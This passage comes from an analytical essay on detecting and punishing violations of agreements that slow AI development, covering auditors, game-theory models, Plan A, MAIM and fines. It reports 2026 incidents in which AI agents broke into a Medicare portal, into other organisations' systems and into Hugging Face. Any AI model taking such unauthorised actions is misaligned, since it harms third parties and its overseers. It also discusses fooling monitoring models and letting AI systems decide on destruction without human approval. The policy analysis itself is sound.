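Evaluators inside a company can look for violations without waiting for an employee to come forward. Scher proposes placing full-time auditors in companies that could easily break an agreement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and they observe operations daily. An auditor with the employee-like access that Amodei proposed could presumably notice a large training run within days, since it would use much of the company's computing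 power.

The other parties would learn of the run only when the auditor told them. METR's November report on Anthropic, for example, came out at least three months after the company had finished the oldest of its unreleased models. Anthropic had broken no agreement, but if an auditor found a violation quickly and then published at that pace, D would still be several months. To be useful, auditors would need the right to alert the other parties immediately, without the company's approval.

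Auditors can also inspect only the companies that let them in. They would shorten the detection lag if a company broke the rules in its own data centres, but would do little to help find a secret state project elsewhere.

Scher thinks automated tools would be the best way to monitor declared companies. An AI model could check all the code a company writes and alert inspectors to possible violations without showing them the rest of the code. It could do this within hours, but inspectors would need to be sure that the company submits all its code and cannot fool the model. Tests of finished AI models could also reveal unexplained improvements, but only after the violator already has the improved model, and they would miss any model the violator keeps secret.

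### What companies have missed in their own systems

AI companies have already made public promises about safety, and the time others took to notice a broken one would be the closest thing to a real detection lag. Baker and colleagues cite 2024 press reports that leading AI companies had fallen short of commitments to invest in safety and had suppressed whistleblowers, but they don't give the dates needed to calculate a lag. These dates may be hard to establish, because a company that promises to invest in safety over several years doesn't break its promise on any particular day. An agreement with a numerical limit on training would make the start of a violation much clearer.

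Three incidents from 2026 are better dated, though none was a breach of an agreement. In each, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) did something their developer had not intended.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, six to eleven weeks later. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event and at least ten days after OpenAI found out.

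On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems in incidents dating back to April. The earliest breach was three to four months old by then. Anthropic may have known about it for some of that time, so the company took at most three to four months to notice it.

The third incident was discovered much faster. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

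These incidents show only how long a developer can overlook events in its own systems. A company that deliberately starts a forbidden training run knows about it from the first day, so the relevant delay is how long it can keep others from finding out. A large run is easier to notice than one agent's visit to a website, but a cheater would try to mislead inspectors, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were not trying to hide these events from themselves.

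Outside inspectors who relied on a company's own records could face similar delays. If they took six to eleven weeks to notice a secret run, they would discover a 29-day run only after it ended, but would catch a 145-day run well before it finished. The faster discovery at Hugging Face may not be a good guide, because that attack had a victim with its own reasons to investigate, which a secret training run lacks.

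## What a cheater would lose after discovery

In "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961), the strategist Fred Iklé wrote that "detecting violations is not enough", because whether a violator gains in the end depends only on the consequences of detection (quoted in Foreign Service Journal, 2009). He thought the arms control debates of the early 1960s, which were mostly about how to detect violations, left out this half of the problem. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) calls his question the fundamental one about compliance.

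Iklé (1960) had made the same argument in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the research organisation RAND. The risk of detection deters a potential violator only if the violator fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He discussed four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further.

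Under an AI agreement, restoration would mean that the other parties resume full-speed development. In the first section's example, developer A does this eight months after B starts cheating. By then B has a four-month head start, which A's restart doesn't remove. The value of any response therefore depends on how soon it takes effect, whether it removes the head start or only stops it from growing, and whether the injured party would carry it out.

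### Going back to the race

Restarting the forbidden work is probably the injured party's fastest response. Under an agreement that relies on monitoring alone, the parties keep large numbers of unrestricted chips and could switch them to forbidden work immediately, as Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. But even if the injured party would rather race than wait, a restart won't deter a cheater that keeps its lead unless racing from ahead is still a bad enough prospect.

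Aarne and Petrie give a simple model of that choice:

- Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side.
- Winning the race is worth V.
- The race ends in catastrophe with probability k. Catastrophe and defeat are both worth 0.
- If there is no catastrophe, the side that cheated first wins with probability f.

Cheating is then worth V(1 − k)f on average, and the agreement is stable if

f < 1/(V(1 − k)).

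The table shows the highest chance of winning at which a potential cheater would still comply.

| Value of winning, V | 10% chance of catastrophe | 30% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 56% | 71% |
| 4 | 28% | 36% |

Aarne and Petrie think V = 1.5 and a 10% chance of catastrophe are reasonable values. With those values, a cheater would need odds of about three to one. They think monitors could probably detect cheating fast enough to keep the cheater's odds below that. They base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They assume the risk would be higher without international coordination.

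The value of V is harder to defend. Aarne and Petrie say that states which value resources in proportion to their quantity would have a V between 2 and 10, while states that mostly want to keep what they have would have a V close to 1. For a government in the bottom row of the table, a level race, in which each side has a 50% chance of winning, is already better than complying. The threat of a restart can't deter that government, however quickly the others detect its cheating.

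A high enough risk of catastrophe makes the agreement stable even if the cheater is sure to win. By the inequality above, this happens when k exceeds 1 − 1/V, which is a third for V = 1.5. (The paper gives the limit as 1/V, which is correct only when V is 2.)

The model also assumes that losing to a rival is no better than extinction. Aarne and Petrie concede that this is unrealistic and that correcting it could make cheating more tempting. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, for example, the 74% limit would fall to 68%.

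### When the restrictions bind only the victims

The chance f depends on how quickly the others can respond, which differs between two kinds of agreement. With flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposed technology, a secure processor on each AI chip reports what the chip has done or restricts what it can do. If the processors only report, the others can restart as soon as they discover cheating, and f stays fairly close to 50%.

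Cheating is harder if the processors enforce the rules, but a state that gets around the restrictions can race while its rivals' chips are still restricted. The rivals have to remove the restrictions before they can respond, which lengthens the response delay and raises f. Suppose the first cheater would have a 55% chance of winning under the reporting system and an 80% chance under the enforcing one. With V = 1.5 and a 10% chance of catastrophe, cheating would be worth 0.74 under reporting and 1.08 under enforcement, compared with 1 for complying.

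The process for updating the rules could make this worse. In one version, the chips stop working unless certain governments regularly approve new software. A government that had freed its own chips from the controls could withhold approval and shut down everyone else's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller number of governments extend the use of the current software. But then a single government might secretly extend its own use of an old, more permissive version.

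How much the enforcing system favours a cheater depends on how the cheater gets around the restrictions. If the cheater has to tamper with chips one at a time, its violation will grow slowly. A software flaw might free a very large number of chips at once, and Aarne and Petrie find it hard to rule that out.

On this measure, an agreement that relies on fast monitoring and leaves the other parties free to respond gives the first cheater the smallest advantage. However, a race could start very suddenly after a breakdown, because everyone's chips are ready. That might deter cheating by raising k, but it would also make any breakdown more dangerous.

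### Inspections and sanctions

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². The coalition could demand inspections to find chips. It would pressure other countries with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, economic sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt the development of superintelligence if necessary.

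The low limit gives the coalition more time to respond. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would reach 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, so nobody could realistically stop a cheater from exceeding the limit. But their 145-day run would be illegal almost from the start, which would give the coalition nearly the whole run to respond. This advantage shrinks as algorithms improve, and Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the limit to become more capable, perhaps much more.

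An inspection can prove suspected cheating, but it doesn't take anything away from the cheater. It can also come too late. The Iran deal allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access to a suspicious site, and by then a 29-day training run would be nearly over.

Sanctions are slower still. The UN imposed them on Iran in 2006, about four years after Natanz was exposed. A ban on chip exports limits how fast the cheater's computing power can grow, but the cheater can still use the chips it already has and whatever it has learned.

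Sanctions are therefore better suited to use against countries that are far behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not restrain others, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A threat of sanctions might work within that time, especially if the two largest powers made it together.

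It is much less convincing against either of those powers. The draft puts the agreement under an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so if one of them cheated, it would help decide the response. In practice, the response would be whatever the other was willing to do alone.

### Plan A and the destruction of chips

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, includes a threat that goes well beyond restoration. *Introducing Plan A* takes seriously the possibility that the deal will collapse and mentions two precedents: New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and expired in 2026, and the Iran deal, which it says barely lasted two years.

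Plan A would let each side destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal began, an arrangement its designers call mutually assured compute destruction. Otherwise, the chips built during the deal would make a race after its collapse much faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, explains this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

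Two proposals could make a cheater lose computing power after discovery. Chips could require a regular code from the rival country and stop working if the codes stopped. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize or destroy them with less risk of a world war than if it attacked the other's home territory.

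The codes could work very quickly, depending on how long each one lasts. Kokotajlo also expects fast detection in declared data centres, because these would publish research logs in real time. He contrasts this with monthly audits, which would leave a company a month to break the rules between visits. Neither method would work on a hidden stock of older chips.

Forethought doubts that either detecting the cheating or destroying the data centres would be fast enough. If a secret advance took only days, a cheater might finish it in time, or copy its models and methods elsewhere just before it lost the data centres. It might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism in advance or sent troops to defend the sites. Destroying the chips would slow the cheater greatly, but the cheater would keep what it had learned and could be first to use any chips it rebuilt. To prevent a quick recovery, the injured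 country would also have to destroy the chip factories and the robots that could build new ones. Under Plan A, those factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy.

Forethought most doubts whether anyone would carry out the threat to punish a cheater. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps a country from attacking. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage the victim from punishing the cheater, since each side can destroy the other's data centres.

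China would have a further reason to hold back. By Forethought's figures, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20%. Each would also have a reserve that the other couldn't destroy, set at its level before the deal, when the United States had 80% and China 8%. If both sides destroyed everything else, China's share of the two countries' computing power would fall from 36% to 9%. A Chinese threat to do this is therefore hard to believe, while the United States would gain relative to China from the same exchange.

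Kokotajlo agrees that the costs would be huge and considers this a strength. Countries would destroy data centres to avoid being completely disempowered, but not over a trade dispute. For lesser violations they would use tariffs and ordinary diplomatic pressure. He also accepts that the threat could fail. A future American government might claim to have found a safe path to superintelligence, and other countries might be too unsure of the danger to act. He thinks the world would still be better off, because it would have had several slower years to prepare.

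That is a reasonable defence of the plan as a whole, but it does little for deterrence. If the others act only when a violation looks catastrophic, a cheater can try to keep each step looking harmless. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company that publishes too little about a new training method. By the time American officials have raised the matter with India, European and American companies have probably copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight because nothing terrible has happened.

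Forethought suggests that AI systems could decide when to destroy the data centres, without human approval. This would remove the hesitation but make false alarms far more dangerous. At the false-alarm rate of 1% a month used earlier, a ten-year deal would have a 70% chance of at least one false alarm. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties would still have to trust the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. Automatic destruction would leave those bodies no time to settle a dispute.

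If Europe caught up as a third power, it would presumably put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could then no longer stop a European breakout by itself and would have to rely on China's help.

### Sabotage without an agreement

States could also threaten to sabotage a dangerous project, with or without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes this kind of deterrence under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), according to Longterm Wiki. Under MAIM, any state that tried to gain sole control of advanced AI would have to expect its rivals to disable the project.

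Sabotage avoids one weakness of Plan A, since the state that punishes the cheater doesn't automatically lose its own data centres. It could also be quick if the saboteur already had access to the target, but gaining access might take a long time.

Sabotage can remove a head start if it comes early enough. A saboteur who ruins an unfinished training run, including the saved copies, wipes out most of what the cheater has gained from it. Once the cheater has finished a model and copied it, the saboteur can only delay further development. To cancel B's four-month head start, A would have to stop B's development for four months, or halve its speed for eight, while A's continued at full speed.

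According to Longterm Wiki, critics from the research institutes MIRI, RAND and IAPS object that rivals may not be able to detect a dangerous project, that nobody has defined what would justify an attack, and that an attack could escalate. They also think the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading, partly because a nuclear attack is obvious, whereas a state would have to sabotage an AI project before its danger was clear.

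Supporters reply that MAIM describes a situation that already exists, and that it could provide a basis for cooperation and verification. The second point seems stronger. An agreement could define the forbidden activity and produce evidence of it, which would at least partly answer the first two objections. It would not remove the risk of escalation, and it would not help much against a hidden data centre, because a saboteur has to know where the target is as well as that it exists. A credible threat of sabotage might encourage states to hide their projects better, which would lengthen the detection lag.

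### Fines, customers and reputation

Companies can't lawfully sabotage a rival, so a pacing agreement among them would have to rely on courts, regulators and customers to punish cheaters. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, provides for internal controls and an external auditor. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that broke it would pay no fine.

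The EU's AI Act is a guide to how large a legal penalty might be. It allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose AI models. But the Act doesn't limit the speed of development, and a law that did might set different fines.

Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion. Both relied on unnamed sources, and neither figure is audited. The table is simple arithmetic for a company with annual revenue of $70 billion. The EU bases its fine on revenue in the previous financial year, so the fine is a smaller share of current revenue for a company that has grown quickly.

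| Penalty | Cost | Equivalent in current revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, if last year's turnover was also $70 billion | $2.1 billion | 11 days |
| Maximum fine, if last year's turnover was a third of that | $0.7 billion | 4 days |
| One-month ban on all sales | $5.8 billion | 1 month |
| Loss of a tenth of sales for a year | $7.0 billion | 5 weeks |

If a head start of a few months raised the company's revenue by 10% for a year, it would bring in $7 billion, more than three times the larger fine. A 3% rise would be enough to cover the fine, or a 6% rise if half the extra revenue went on costs. If the company had only a 32% chance of being caught, as in Gan's example, the expected fine would fall to less than $0.7 billion.

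A fine also leaves the cheater with its models and doesn't slow its development. In the AI race that Han and colleagues modelled, a penalty on income made almost no difference when the prize was large and could be won soon. The same is probably true here if companies believe that the first to automate AI research will gain far more than a year's revenue. A legal case may well also last longer than the cheater's lead.

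Losing customers could hurt a cheater more, but it isn't clear that they would leave. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's reported annualised revenue rose from over $40 billion in mid-August to nearly $70 billion by the end of September. This is weak evidence, since the figures may not be comparable and OpenAI had not broken an agreement. Still, customers choose a model largely for what it can do, and a cheater would have a better one to sell, while most of the danger from its cheating would fall on people other than its customers.

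A regulator that could suspend licences could forbid a cheating company to sell or use the new model until its rivals had caught up, which would take away much of the value of the head start. The ban on sales would be easy to check, but checking the ban on internal use, which matters most if the model can speed up research, would require inspectors inside the company.

The most direct way to remove a lead would be to make the cheater share its methods with the other parties. Plan A would already require companies to publish their research, partly so that others can catch up. After a violation, the same rule would leave the cheater with little advantage, but it would also give its rivals a capability they had all agreed not to develop yet.
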